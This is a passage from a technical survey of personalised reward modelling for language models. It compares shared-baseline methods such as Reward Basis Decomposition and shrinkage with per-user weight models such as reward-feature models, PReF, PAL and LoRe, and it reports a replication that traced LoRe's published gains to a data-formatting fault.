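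Setting the gate once per prompt also avoids circular preferences, which could arise if it were set separately for each pair of responses. Suppose it opened only for pairs that differed by more than 0.7 in religious content. Take three consolations with clarity and religious content of A = (0.2, 0), B = (0.1, 0.5) and C = (0, 1). The gate stays closed for A against B and for B against C, so the baseline ranks A above B and B above C. It opens for A against C, and the user who likes religious content prefers C to A. Best-of-n selection then has no consistent scores to use.

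Several published methods contain something like a gate. One places it on people. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, assumed that most raters share a common preference and that a small subset departs from it strongly. They extended the model to Bradley–Terry choices in *From Social to Individuals* (2018):

P(u prefers i to j) = σ((φ_i − φ_j) · (η + ξ_u) + γ_u).

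Here φ_i lists the features of item i, η is the common preference and ξ_u is the personal deviation, so the model closely resembles Reward Basis Decomposition. The extra term γ_u captures a careless rater's habit of clicking the same side of the screen, which might otherwise show up in the model as personal taste.

The main difference is the penalty. A squared penalty shrinks small deviations but hardly ever makes them exactly zero. Xu and colleagues penalise the unsquared length of ξ_u, which keeps a person's deviation at exactly zero until the evidence for it passes a threshold. Their procedure starts with everyone's deviation at zero, and the deviations of the people who differ most become nonzero first. They use cross-validation (testing on parts of the data held back in turn) to choose when to stop. Once a person's deviation is nonzero, it applies to all of that person's comparisons,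 including those on which everybody agrees.

In a simulation with 100 raters, this model got 18% of held-out comparisons wrong, against 31% for the best of seven methods that fit one ranking for everyone. But each of the ten components of a simulated rater's deviation had a 40% chance of being non-zero, so nearly every rater departed from the common preference in some way. The simulation supports allowing for personal deviations, but it does not test a gate in the situation the researchers designed it for, where most people share one taste.

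Other gates depend on the query. *PersonaDual* (2026) trains a language model to choose between a general and a personalised mode, given the query and a description of the user. The model first learns both modes from examples, then reinforcement learning improves its choice between them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sorts queries by written criteria. A query counts as non-personalisable if, for example, it has a single correct answer, or asks for a translation or only for reformatting. Query type is an imperfect proxy for disagreement. People can agree about the best answer to an open-ended question, and under the same criteria, responses on a factual topic can still differ in detail or emphasis to suit different people.

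*Judging the Judges* (2026) sets an explicit threshold for disagreement between two AI judges. The method divides the difference between their ratings by the largest difference the scale allows, so ratings of 2 and 5 on a five-point scale give 0.75. If the result is above the threshold, the method replaces the response's reward with the average for the other responses in its group, so the response has no effect on training. The average-user proposal would instead use disagreement to personalise responses.

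None of these methods personalises responses only when measured disagreement among human raters passes a threshold. The average-user proposal seems to call for such a rule, which appears to be untested.

### Baselines in recommender systems and Community Notes

Recommender systems have long combined a shared baseline with personal terms. Bose and colleagues place LoRe in this tradition, citing a 2009 article by Yehuda Koren, Robert Bell and Chris Volinsky on predicting film ratings. The standard model there is

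predicted rating = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u.

μ is the average of all ratings, b_i is how far film i stands above or below that average, and b_u is how generous or harsh user u tends to be. The sum of these three terms is the baseline predictor. The product q_i · p_u adds the match between the film's characteristics and the user's tastes. If the average rating is 3.6, a film stands 0.6 above it and a user rates 0.4 below it, the baseline prediction is 3.8. If the film is strong in a quality that the user dislikes, the product might then lower the prediction by 0.45.

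When a user compares two films, μ and b_u cancel out, leaving

(b_i − b_j) + (q_i − q_j) · p_u.

Reward Basis Decomposition has this structure, a shared difference plus a personal one, but it obtains the terms differently. A film service can learn b_i from thousands of ratings of the same film, whereas a chatbot's response is usually new. Bose and colleagues note that there are far too many possible prompts and responses to learn a separate entry for each, so the reward model has to calculate both parts from the text.

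Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers add context to posts and rate each other's notes, uses almost the same formula for a different purpose:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

The rater's intercept i_u measures how lenient the rater is in general. The factors f_u and f_n place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints that the system learns from the ratings, and their product is high when a note matches the rater's viewpoint. The note's intercept i_n is the support that remains after the model has accounted for viewpoint. The system shows a note as helpful only if this intercept is high, so a high average rating is not enough.

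Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and 90% of them have a factor of 1 while 10% have −1. Note P has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.05, so its predicted ratings are 0.65 from the large group and 0.55 from the small one. Note Q has an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.4, so its predicted ratings are 0.8 and 0. Q has the higher average rating, 0.72 against 0.64, but P has the higher intercept because both groups find it fairly helpful.

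As with w̄ and δ_u, a constant can move between the two parts. If the developer measures viewpoints from the average rater by subtracting 0.8 from every rater's factor, the same predictions require intercepts of 0.24 for P and 0.32 for Q, which ranks Q above P. Community Notes discourages this by penalising intercepts more heavily than factors, so that the model attributes as much as it can to viewpoint.

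Reward Basis Decomposition penalises the personal part more heavily, which puts its baseline at the average. If 90% of people give religious content a weight of 1.5 and 10% give it −1.5, the baseline weight is about 1.2, and a new user gets religious consolation by default. This is the better guess for an unknown user, since it suits nine people in ten, but it reflects the majority's side of a dispute, not a shared opinion. Penalising the shared part more heavily instead would not fix this, because the personal deviations could then absorb the shared liking for clarity as well. A developer would need a further rule to limit the baseline to common ground, such as including a feature only if nearly everyone weights it in the same direction.

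### Shrinking individual estimates towards the average

The remaining problem is how far to trust a few choices from one person. Statisticians have a standard answer, known as shrinkage, which goes back to work by Charles Stein, Bradley Efron, Carl Morris and others in the middle of the twentieth century. It blends the estimate from the person's own data with the estimate for the whole group:

estimate for person j = ω_j × (own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (group estimate), where ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j).

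The variance τ² measures how much people really differ, and V_j measures how uncertain person j's own estimate is (V_j is unrelated to the matrix V above). If people hardly differ, ω_j is near 0 and everyone gets the group estimate. If someone has supplied a lot of data, V_j is small and their own estimate gets most of the weight.

Suppose raters' average scores on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 10 between people, so τ² is 100, and each single rating has a noise variance of 625. For a rater with one rating, ω is 100 / 725, or 0.14. With five ratings, V_j falls to 125 and ω rises to 0.44, and with 25 ratings ω is 0.8. If a rater's ratings average 20 points above the norm, the estimate for that rater would be 3 points above it after one rating, 9 after five and 16 after 25.

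The squared penalty on δ_u works in much the same way. For simple averages with squared errors, it gives exactly this formula, and a heavier penalty corresponds to a smaller τ². Shrinkage is therefore a reason to prefer a baseline with small deviations over separate estimates for each person, even for someone who believes everybody is different.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to the way raters use a scale, since one rater's 60 may express the same approval as another's 80. It first trains a shared reward model on pooled PRISM comparisons, then fits a line for each rater, score = α_j × reward + β_j. The slope α_j measures how much of the scale the rater uses, and the offset β_j measures how generously they mark. Finally, it shrinks each slope and offset towards the population's. To estimate how much raters truly differ, it takes the variance of the fitted slopes or offsets and subtracts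 the part that noise would produce.

Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters, predicting ratings left out of the fitting. Errors are in points on the scale, as root mean squares:

| Method | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted reward scores | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

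Most of the improvement comes from treating raters separately, and shrinkage adds a little more, especially when data are scarce. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match a single line for everyone, whereas shrunken lines beat it with five or more. At around three ratings, even shrinkage did worse than the single line, so Raj recommends using that line until a rater has supplied five, a simple rule based on the amount of data instead of the amount of disagreement. When the method predicted each rater's later ratings from earlier ones, it still reduced the error by 7.55%.

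These figures show that PRISM's raters differ consistently in how they mark, but they don't show that raters prefer different responses. Shrinking the offsets alone produced a 7.46% reduction, and a gain of this kind appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward scores. Neither an offset nor a positive slope can change the order in which a person ranks responses, so accuracy in predicting which of two responses a rater preferred was 68.34% with and without the shrunken personal lines. The formula for the value of knowing the user gives zero for an adjustment that leaves everyone on the same side of 0.5.

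Such corrections may still help indirectly. In a separate experiment, Raj used the corrected scores to relabel comparisons and trained new language models on them. Accuracy for people outside the training data rose by about 13 percentage points on one model and 9 on another. The corrections also remove a false sign of disagreement, since two raters who rank responses identically can give them very different scores.

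Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, and Raj warns that if members of under-represented groups tend to supply fewer ratings, it will understate how they differ from that average. A developer could not avoid this by using group averages instead of individual ones. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable relation to raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

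## The case for a separate reward function for each person

A shared baseline works worst for people who are far from the average and have made few choices. Some researchers therefore reject the average as a starting point. They argue that averaging erases minorities and that developers should align a model with the individual using it.

### What averaging does to minorities

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training fits a model to a hypothetical average user who matches no real person well. In one example, 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on the pooled data produces a direct model, which suits the 40% badly. The same person can also be in the minority on several matters. If 60% of people share the majority's taste in directness, 60% in formality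 and 60% in level of detail, and these tastes are unrelated, only 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) side with the majority on all three.

Some groups lose out more than others. Gârbacea cites research by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models express opinions closer to those of liberal, educated Western groups than to those of other groups. Barreto and colleagues argue that reward models fitted to the average exclude "outlier" preferences, and that adapting to individuals would help people with minority views participate more fully in public debate.

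Gârbacea also appeals to a 1950 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options without regard to the others. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not carry over directly to RLHF, which fits numerical rewards, and uses it only to argue that no way of combining preferences is neutral. That is right, but it does not by itself justify personal rewards. Averaging is a value choice that people can defend, as Shirali and colleagues do. A developer who personalises also still has to combine preferences when one response serves several people, such as a summary for a team.

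The bolder claim that personalisation makes people in the minority better off and nobody worse off holds only if the system knows every user perfectly. A real system makes mistakes, and some of them, as in the earlier calculation, affect people who would have been happy with the popular response. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on the LaMP benchmark, but LaMP tests tasks such as generating text to suit a particular person, not whether a reward model can predict that person's choices.

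One objection is that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that these users have nothing to compare their model with, and that overall satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both points are fair, but they show only that the loss could be large. Another objection is that personalisation is too expensive. Gârbacea replies that small sets of personal parameters add little expense, and cites a system that serves thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. Expense is a weak objection to methods that store only a few dozen numbers per person.

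A more serious worry is that nobody could hold a billion models that behave differently to a common standard. Gârbacea would therefore limit personalisation. Style, tone, length and technical level could vary freely. Personalisation on value-laden topics would need safeguards such as transparency and user control, and factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea considers the risks of echo chambers and flattery manageable within these limits.

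This brings the position close to the average-user proposal, but the two differ on how the model should respond within the bounds. The average-user proposal starts from the average rater's choice of tone or detail, whereas Gârbacea wants the model to learn each person's preference.

Even one reward function per person may be too coarse. Barreto and colleagues note that the same user can play different roles at the office and at home, or on weekdays and at weekends. A fixed function averages over those situations much as a pooled model averages over people.

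### Shared features and personal weights

Training an entirely separate reward model for each person is hardly practical. When Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tried it with simulated users in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, it needed about 25 times as much data from each user as a method that shares what it learns across people. Most supporters of personal rewards therefore share part of the model and keep only a small part separate for each person.

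The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues is a clear example. A function φ(x, y) turns each prompt and response into d numbers, called reward features, which are the same for everyone. Each person h has d weights, w_h, and their reward is the weighted sum of the features:

r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩ = φ₁(x, y) w_h1 + … + φ_d(x, y) w_hd.

The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chance that this person prefers y to y′:

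P(y preferred to y′, given x and h) = σ(⟨φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), w_h⟩).

A feature can be any quality that helps explain people's choices, and a negative weight means the person dislikes that quality. Nobody has to name these qualities, since the model learns them from the comparisons. The formula resembles Reward Basis Decomposition without the shared weights w̄.

In training, each comparison carries a number identifying its rater. The developer adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together to minimise the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, scoring each comparison with its rater's own reward function. Every rater's choices affect the features, but only rater h's choices affect w_h. Barreto and colleagues built φ from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, by replacing its final layer with d outputs. With too few features, the model misses real differences in taste, and with too many,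 it can become a collection of nearly independent models, one per rater, that are of little use for a new user.

Adapting to a new user is much simpler, because the developer freezes the features and fits only the user's weights to that person's choices. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

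Suppose the two features are brevity and formality, and a new user makes two choices. The first chosen response is 0.5 higher than the rejected one on brevity and 2 lower on formality. The second is 1 higher on brevity and 1 lower on formality. If the user's weights were (1, 1), these choices would have probabilities σ(−1.5) = 0.18 and σ(0) = 0.5, for a joint probability of 0.09. With weights of (1, −1), the probabilities would be σ(2.5) = 0.92 and σ(2) = 0.88, for a joint probability of 0.81. The fit therefore favours the second set of weights, which describes a user who likes brief, informal responses.

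Weights of (10, −10) would fit these two choices even better, and (100, −100) better still. To stop the weights from growing when there is so little data, Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on their squared size. This pulls them towards zero, and a person whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all responses. In Reward Basis Decomposition, the penalty instead pulls a new user towards the average rater.

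This difference matters most before the user has made any choices, when weights of zero give the system no way to rank responses. Chen and colleagues suggest starting a new user at the average of the users already in the model, so even a method designed around individuals can default to the average rater.

### How many raters, and how many choices from each

The error bound of Barreto and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also bears on how a developer should spend a labelling budget. Suppose m raters each label n comparisons, the developer selects the best-fitting of |C| candidate models, and the loss on each comparison lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the selected model is at most 2ε above that of the best candidate, where

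ε = (1 / 3m) × [L + √(L² + 18 m L (V_within / n + V_between))] and L = ln(2|C| / δ).

V_within measures how much the loss varies across comparisons made by the same person. V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person, which it will if the model suits some people better than others.

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces only the V_within / n term. A developer who collected a million choices from each of ten people would still have data on only ten people. Adding raters reduces the whole bound, including the part due to differences between people.

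If m raters each label n comparisons, the variance of the measured average loss is (V_within / n + V_between) / m. Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and the budget is 6,000 comparisons. The standard deviation is about 0.013 with 60 raters labelling 100 comparisons each, and about 0.003 with 6,000 raters labelling one each. For a fixed budget, the variance is always lowest when n is 1.

This is good advice for finding out how well a given model serves a population, but it is awkward for learning personal weights. The calculation assumes a fixed set of candidate models, whereas every extra rater adds d new weights to a reward-feature model. If each rater made only one choice, the developer could explain every choice perfectly with almost any features by picking suitable weights for each rater, and would learn very little about which features people care about. A developer who wants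 to fit personal weights therefore needs several choices from each person, even though the bound is a reason to recruit more raters instead.

The same formula gives the number of extra raters that personalising requires when everyone agrees. For a given ε, the number of raters needed is proportional to L, which grows with the number of candidate models. If personal weights raised the number of candidates from a million to a trillion, with δ at 0.05 and the variances unchanged, L would rise from 17.5 to 31.3. The developer would need 79% more raters for the same guarantee and would gain nothing from the extra raters.

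### Tests with simulated users

To test the model, Barreto and colleagues simulated people whose tastes they knew exactly. They chose 13 features that a computer can calculate, such as the length of a response, its average sentence length, its share of adjectives and how many of its words also appear in the prompt. Each simulated person liked or disliked each feature, with equal strength, and always picked the response with the higher total score. In the main setting, each person had a 70% chance of liking any given feature, so two people disagreed about it 42% of the time.

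The researchers trained on 60 raters and then adapted to 500 new users, using ten choices from each. The reward-feature model, with 32 learned features, predicted 70.5% of the new users' choices on held-out comparisons. A single reward model for everyone predicted 62.6%. Adapting only the last layer of that single model to each user raised this only slightly, to 62.9%.

The weak result for the last-layer method suggests that personal weights help little unless the features are also learned with rater identities. When some raters like adjectives and others dislike them, their choices partly cancel out in the pooled data, so training a single model on that data does little to make it represent adjectives. However, the last-layer method also had to fit 1,024 weights, rather than 32, from ten choices, which may explain part of its weak result.

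The number of choices made a large difference:

| Choices from each new user | Accuracy of the reward-feature model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five choices or fewer, the personal model did worse than the single model's 62.6%. A new user would have been better off with the average rater's preferences until they had made between five and ten choices. Given these results, a model that starts from the average and moves away from it as the user makes more choices seems worth testing, but Barreto and colleagues did not test one.

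The experiment also favoured personalisation in other ways. The simulated people never contradicted themselves, and each of the 60 raters supplied about 3,200 labels during training, far more than a typical rater in Community Alignment. The result shows that the method can recover stable individual tastes from plentiful, clean data, but it does not show that real people have such tastes.

In the first version of the paper, Barreto and colleagues trained on 120 simulated raters, most of whom cared mainly about one of the four qualities that GPT-4 had scored. They then adapted to three new users. Adaptation hardly helped two of them, who agreed with the majority of single-quality raters on 68% and 70% of test comparisons. It clearly helped the third, who valued helpfulness and truthfulness but disliked responses that followed instructions closely.

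When the researchers replaced the raters with groups with opposite tastes, the single model fell to chance, while the reward-feature model did about as well as before. In a related test with opposed raters and simpler features, they adapted the reward-feature model to 30 choices from each user and used it to select from 40 responses. Excluding ties, one user preferred its selection to the single model's 66% of the time.

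These results support the argument about minorities but also limit it, because personal rewards help people whose tastes are unusual among the raters and do little for everybody else. Later tests that used existing reward models as raters suggest the same.

Barreto and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model. They showed ten of a user's choices to two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to judge the next comparison. For users with the 13 tastes, both did about as well as chance. However, the researchers told the models to judge impartially and objectively, and did not explain that the earlier choices came from the person whose taste the models had to predict. Both models also date from 2024. The result is therefore weak evidence against showing a user's past choices to a current model.

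### Choosing which questions to ask

If a system needs ten or more choices from each user, it helps to choose the questions well. Shenfeld and colleagues independently developed the same weighted-sum model, which they call PReF, and concentrated on how to choose those questions.

After each answer, PReF refits the user's weights w and works out which differences between responses it is still unsure about. Write Δ for the difference in features between two responses, and Δ_s for the difference in question s, which the user has already answered. PReF's uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

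√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ), where H = β I + the sum over past questions of σ′(w · Δ_s) Δ_s Δ_sᵀ.

The matrix H measures how much the user's answers have revealed about each combination of features. I is the identity matrix, β is the strength of the penalty on the weights, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is largest when the predicted probability is near one half.

Suppose a user has answered five questions about pairs that differed by 1 in formality and not at all in length, all of them close calls, and β is 0.1. The entry for formality in H is 0.1 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.35, while the entry for length is still 0.1. For a new pair that differs by 1 in formality, the uncertainty is 1 / √1.35 = 0.86. For one that differs by 1 in length, it is 1 / √0.1 = 3.16, so the next question should be about length. PReF then generates two responses that differ as much as possible in the uncertain direction.

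In simulations, 15 questions chosen in this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. PReF needed only five answers to beat a single reward model, whereas the reward-feature model needed more. This is probably because one of the two groups of simulated users in the PReF tests had only two distinctive traits each, drawn from a list covering seven qualities, while Barreto and colleagues gave theirs 13 tastes. The number of answers a system needs therefore depends on how many independent tastes real people have.

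Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's preferences, and the other 15 pairs each contained a personalised response and an ordinary one from GPT-4o. The volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

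This evidence from real people is welcome, but it does not show that individual differences produced the gain. The study did not include responses rewritten to suit the average volunteer. If most volunteers wanted shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, a single reward model shared by all volunteers could have won many of the same comparisons.

PReF also did better than asking people to describe their preferences. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for how they wanted a model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary ones in 61.9% of comparisons, while PReF's responses did so in 76.7% after five choices. Language models stood in for the participants in this test, so it may favour preferences that language models can easily imitate.

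### Other ways to represent a person

Several related methods differ mainly in which tastes they can represent. LoRe requires each person's weights on its shared scoring functions to be non-negative and add up to one, so two users cannot have opposite tastes on the same function. If a function rewards formality, every user must either like formality or ignore it, and LoRe has to learn a second function to represent people who dislike it. Barreto and colleagues think this constraint makes the model slightly less expressive.

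The restriction limits the harm from badly estimated weights, which matters for the average-user proposal. A LoRe user's reward gap is a weighted average of the gaps on the shared functions, so if every function scores the same response higher, every possible user's reward does too, however wrong the estimated weights are. The reward-feature model lacks this protection, because a mistaken negative weight can make it recommend a response that scores worse on every feature. LoRe loses it too if even one function scores the worse response higher. LoRe's published accuracy figures, which needed a later correction, do not show whether the restriction helps.

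Chen and colleagues represent a person in *PAL* by an ideal point instead of a set of likes and dislikes. In one version of the method, a response scores higher the closer it is to the person's ideal:

r_h(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_h)‖², where a_h = w_h1 p₁ + … + w_hK p_K.

The function f places responses and ideal points in a common space, and the points p₁ to p_K are the prototypes that all users share. The weights are again non-negative and add up to one. An ideal point can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. Suppose only length matters, f leaves it unchanged, and the two prototypes are at 50 and 250 words. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of 100 words, and prefers a response of 120 words to one of 60. A weight on length alone would always favour the longest or the shortest response. But a blend of these prototypes cannot exceed 250 words, so it cannot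 represent someone who wants 400.

PAL predicted new users' preferences well on a version of the Reddit summary data in which most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With ten choices from each new user, it predicted 91.6% of their preferences. A rival method that personalised direct preference optimisation reached 91.0% for users in its training data but only 55.3% for new ones, which shows why a method needs to be able to adapt to new users. However, Chen and colleagues defined the preferences in this test by summary length instead of using the raters' real choices. Extra prototypes had hardly helped to predict those real choices.

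Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids fitting weights for each new user. As Bose and colleagues describe it, an encoder network takes in the user's past choices and produces a code, z_h. A second network then scores responses in the light of that code:

r_h(x, y) = R(e(x, y), z_h).

Variational preference learning allows more complicated tastes than a weighted sum. A new user needs no separate round of training, but the system depends on how well the encoder has learned to interpret choices. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues on simulated users, variational preference learning scored 78% after five answers, about the same as PReF. It reached 80% after ten answers and stayed there after 20, while PReF rose to 85%. PAL scored only 61% after 20. When Barreto and colleagues tested raters that both models had seen in training, variational preference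 learning scored 61.5% and the reward-feature model scored 61.6%.

### Representing uncertainty about a user

A single set of weights does not show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has made three choices and someone who has made 300 can end up with the same weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by representing each user as a probability distribution.

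Their encoder turns each of the user's choices into an estimated position μ_i in a space of tastes, with a variance σ_i² that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The method then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones:

μ_u = (sum of μ_i / σ_i²) / (sum of 1 / σ_i²) and σ_u² = 1 / (sum of 1 / σ_i²).

The space also contains a fixed number of shared styles, each with its own position, spread and scoring function. The closer a user's distribution is to a style, the more weight that style gets in the user's reward. As in LoRe, the weights add up to one. Adding a new user takes only a pass through the encoder, with no fitting. Lee and colleagues report that the method was more accurate than PReF, LoRe, PAL and variational preference learning on all three datasets they tried, including PRISM.

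The combined variance misses the uncertainty that arises when a user's choices disagree. Suppose formality runs from −1 to 1, and two choices each have a variance of 1. If both point to 1, the user's position is 1 and the combined variance is 0.5. If one points to 1 and the other to −1, the position is 0 and the combined variance is still 0.5, although the second user's preference is much less clear.

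The conflict affects the weights instead, because a user halfway between two styles gets about half of each. Lee and colleagues use this in training. When a user's styles disagree about a comparison, the method moves the predicted probability towards 50%:

P(chosen response preferred) = σ(μ_Δ / √(1 + π σ_Δ² / 8)),

where μ_Δ is the weighted average of the styles' reward gaps and σ_Δ² is their variance. If one style favours a response by 2, the other opposes it by 1, and each has half the weight, then μ_Δ is 0.5 and σ_Δ² is 2.25. The predicted probability falls from 62% to 59%.

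The adjustment makes the prediction more cautious but cannot change which response ranks higher, because dividing the gap by a positive number preserves its sign. A user whose choices conflict gets an even blend of the nearby styles, which is close to the average rater's view only if those styles are about equally popular. If 90% of people prefer formal responses, a system with a shared baseline would favour formality until the user's choices indicated otherwise.

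## Whether preference data reveal stable individual differences

Every method for fitting personal rewards assumes that people's choices reflect stable individual tastes. Simulated users have such tastes because researchers build them in. The question is still open for real raters, and in the most direct test so far, modelling each person's tastes did not help predict their choices.

### A test on real raters

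Eldagla and colleagues applied Reward Basis Decomposition to 200 raters from Community Alignment. They used only English conversations and raters with at least 50 usable comparisons. The sampled raters had a median of 225. They set aside 20% of conversation turns for choosing the settings and another 20% for the final test. Each choice among four responses produced three comparisons, and splitting by turn kept these together so that the same choice could not appear in both training and testing.

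The underlying reward model, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, predicted 64% of the held-out choices on its own. The shared direction raised this by about 3 percentage points. The personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, indistinguishable from zero. The margin covers the spread across settings and random starting points, but not the uncertainty from testing only 200 people.

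A heavy penalty on the deviations could have produced this result by shrinking them to zero, so the researchers tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty. The deviations never made a measurable difference. They also did not help for the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

The researchers also tested adaptation to new users. They fitted the model on 140 raters, froze everything shared, and fitted only a personal deviation for each of the other 60:

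| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction only | With a personal deviation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat the shared direction, although the gaps are small enough that some may be due to chance. The shared direction beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on these newcomers, who were not in its training data.

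The results were similar in PRISM. Among 1,029 of its participants, the shared direction correctly predicted 63.3% of held-out comparisons, against 59.0% for the original model. A person's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than that of a randomly chosen person. But PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person, so this result is weaker evidence that personal tastes are absent.

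The average rater's preferences, by contrast, were easy to estimate. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a direction to each. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as the other half's own direction did (67.0% against 67.2%). But this average did not carry over between datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, worse than the original reward model's 63.6%. An apparently general human baseline may therefore depend heavily on who the raters were, what they asked and how the researchers generated the responses.

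### What the method can and cannot detect

A null result could mean that raters have no stable personal tastes, or that the method cannot detect them. To test the second possibility, Eldagla and colleagues planted tastes and tried to recover them.

One control used 60 artificial raters, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. They all judged responses from the same pool of 1,200, and each supplied about 240 comparisons, close to the median in the Community Alignment sample. A single direction for all raters predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each rater's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a rater's own direction was about 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. On the two real datasets, that advantage was about zero.

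The other control used real PRISM embeddings with only 15 comparisons per person. The researchers removed any existing preference along one direction, then added an artificial one, so that half the people favoured that direction and half opposed it. Accuracy rose from 54% without the added signal to 83% with it, so 15 comparisons can evidently be enough to reveal a preference.

The planted tastes were very strong, though. Even the weaker of the two signals added to PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If such differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, one direction would carry about 1/64 of their length, and the added signal would be about 32 times larger than that. Real embeddings are less even, but a taste that only slightly influences someone's choices would still be much harder to detect. The artificial raters were also unrealistically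 decisive, because the researchers discarded pairs between which a persona was nearly indifferent. Even so, the method matched only about half of the personas to their own planted direction.

Both controls also cannot show whether the embedding contains the qualities on which real people differ. The researchers defined each planted taste as a direction in the embedding, so the embedding was bound to contain it.

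Eldagla and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out "weaker or differently encoded individual preferences". They describe the null result as a finding about what their method can recover with this representation, model type and dataset, not as evidence that individual preferences are absent.

### A formatting fault in LoRe

LoRe had appeared to show the opposite. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for LoRe, against 62.5% for a single reward model fitted to the same data and 58.0% for the original reward model. LoRe scored equally well on new users, with fewer than four examples from each. A gain of 8.5 points over the single model from so little data would be strong evidence of personal taste.

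When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found that it stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected response reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. Held-out accuracy was about 98% with this fault. After the researchers formatted both responses identically, it fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

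Testing on held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem, because they contained the same brackets. The researchers also found and corrected an error in the code, which had used an internal column of the network's weights instead of the reward model's scoring layer. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe memorised its raters' choices, predicting 99.5% of those in the training data but only 61% of held-out ones, about 3 points below the original model.

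It is still unclear how much of the published gain the formatting fault explains. The published figure was 71%, not 98%, and brackets should have helped the single reward model just as much. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference in reported accuracy to the preprocessing, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, who developed LoRe. As of early December 2026, Bose and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or reply.

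Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on data from 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, which the later study did not re-examine. They trained on half of these people and adapted to the other half with 50 examples from each. With 100 comparisons from each training rater, LoRe scored 65.6% and a single reward model 60.0%. With 150, the scores were 66.5% and 63.7%. LoRe's advantage halved with the additional data, so at least some of it may have come from learning efficiently rather than from learning individual tastes.

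The episode suggests that other claims about personalisation should be tested against a single reward model fitted to the same data. On PRISM, the shared direction alone beat the off-the-shelf model by more than 4 points, and researchers who didn't make that comparison could credit the whole gain to personalisation. Researchers can also predict one person's choices with another person's weights. If accuracy does not fall, the weights contain nothing personal. An accuracy of 98% should have looked suspicious for human preferences, given how often raters disagree. Any later study that took its data from LoRe's code without fixing the code would have the same fault.

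*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports that, across three datasets and four model sizes, a reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict which method would produce the best personalised text. With models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, retrieving a user's relevant past examples and putting them in the prompt beat every reward-based method, as measured by word overlap with what the user had written. Personalisation may therefore work in use even if it does not improve reward accuracy.

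### Predicting individual judges from their own examples

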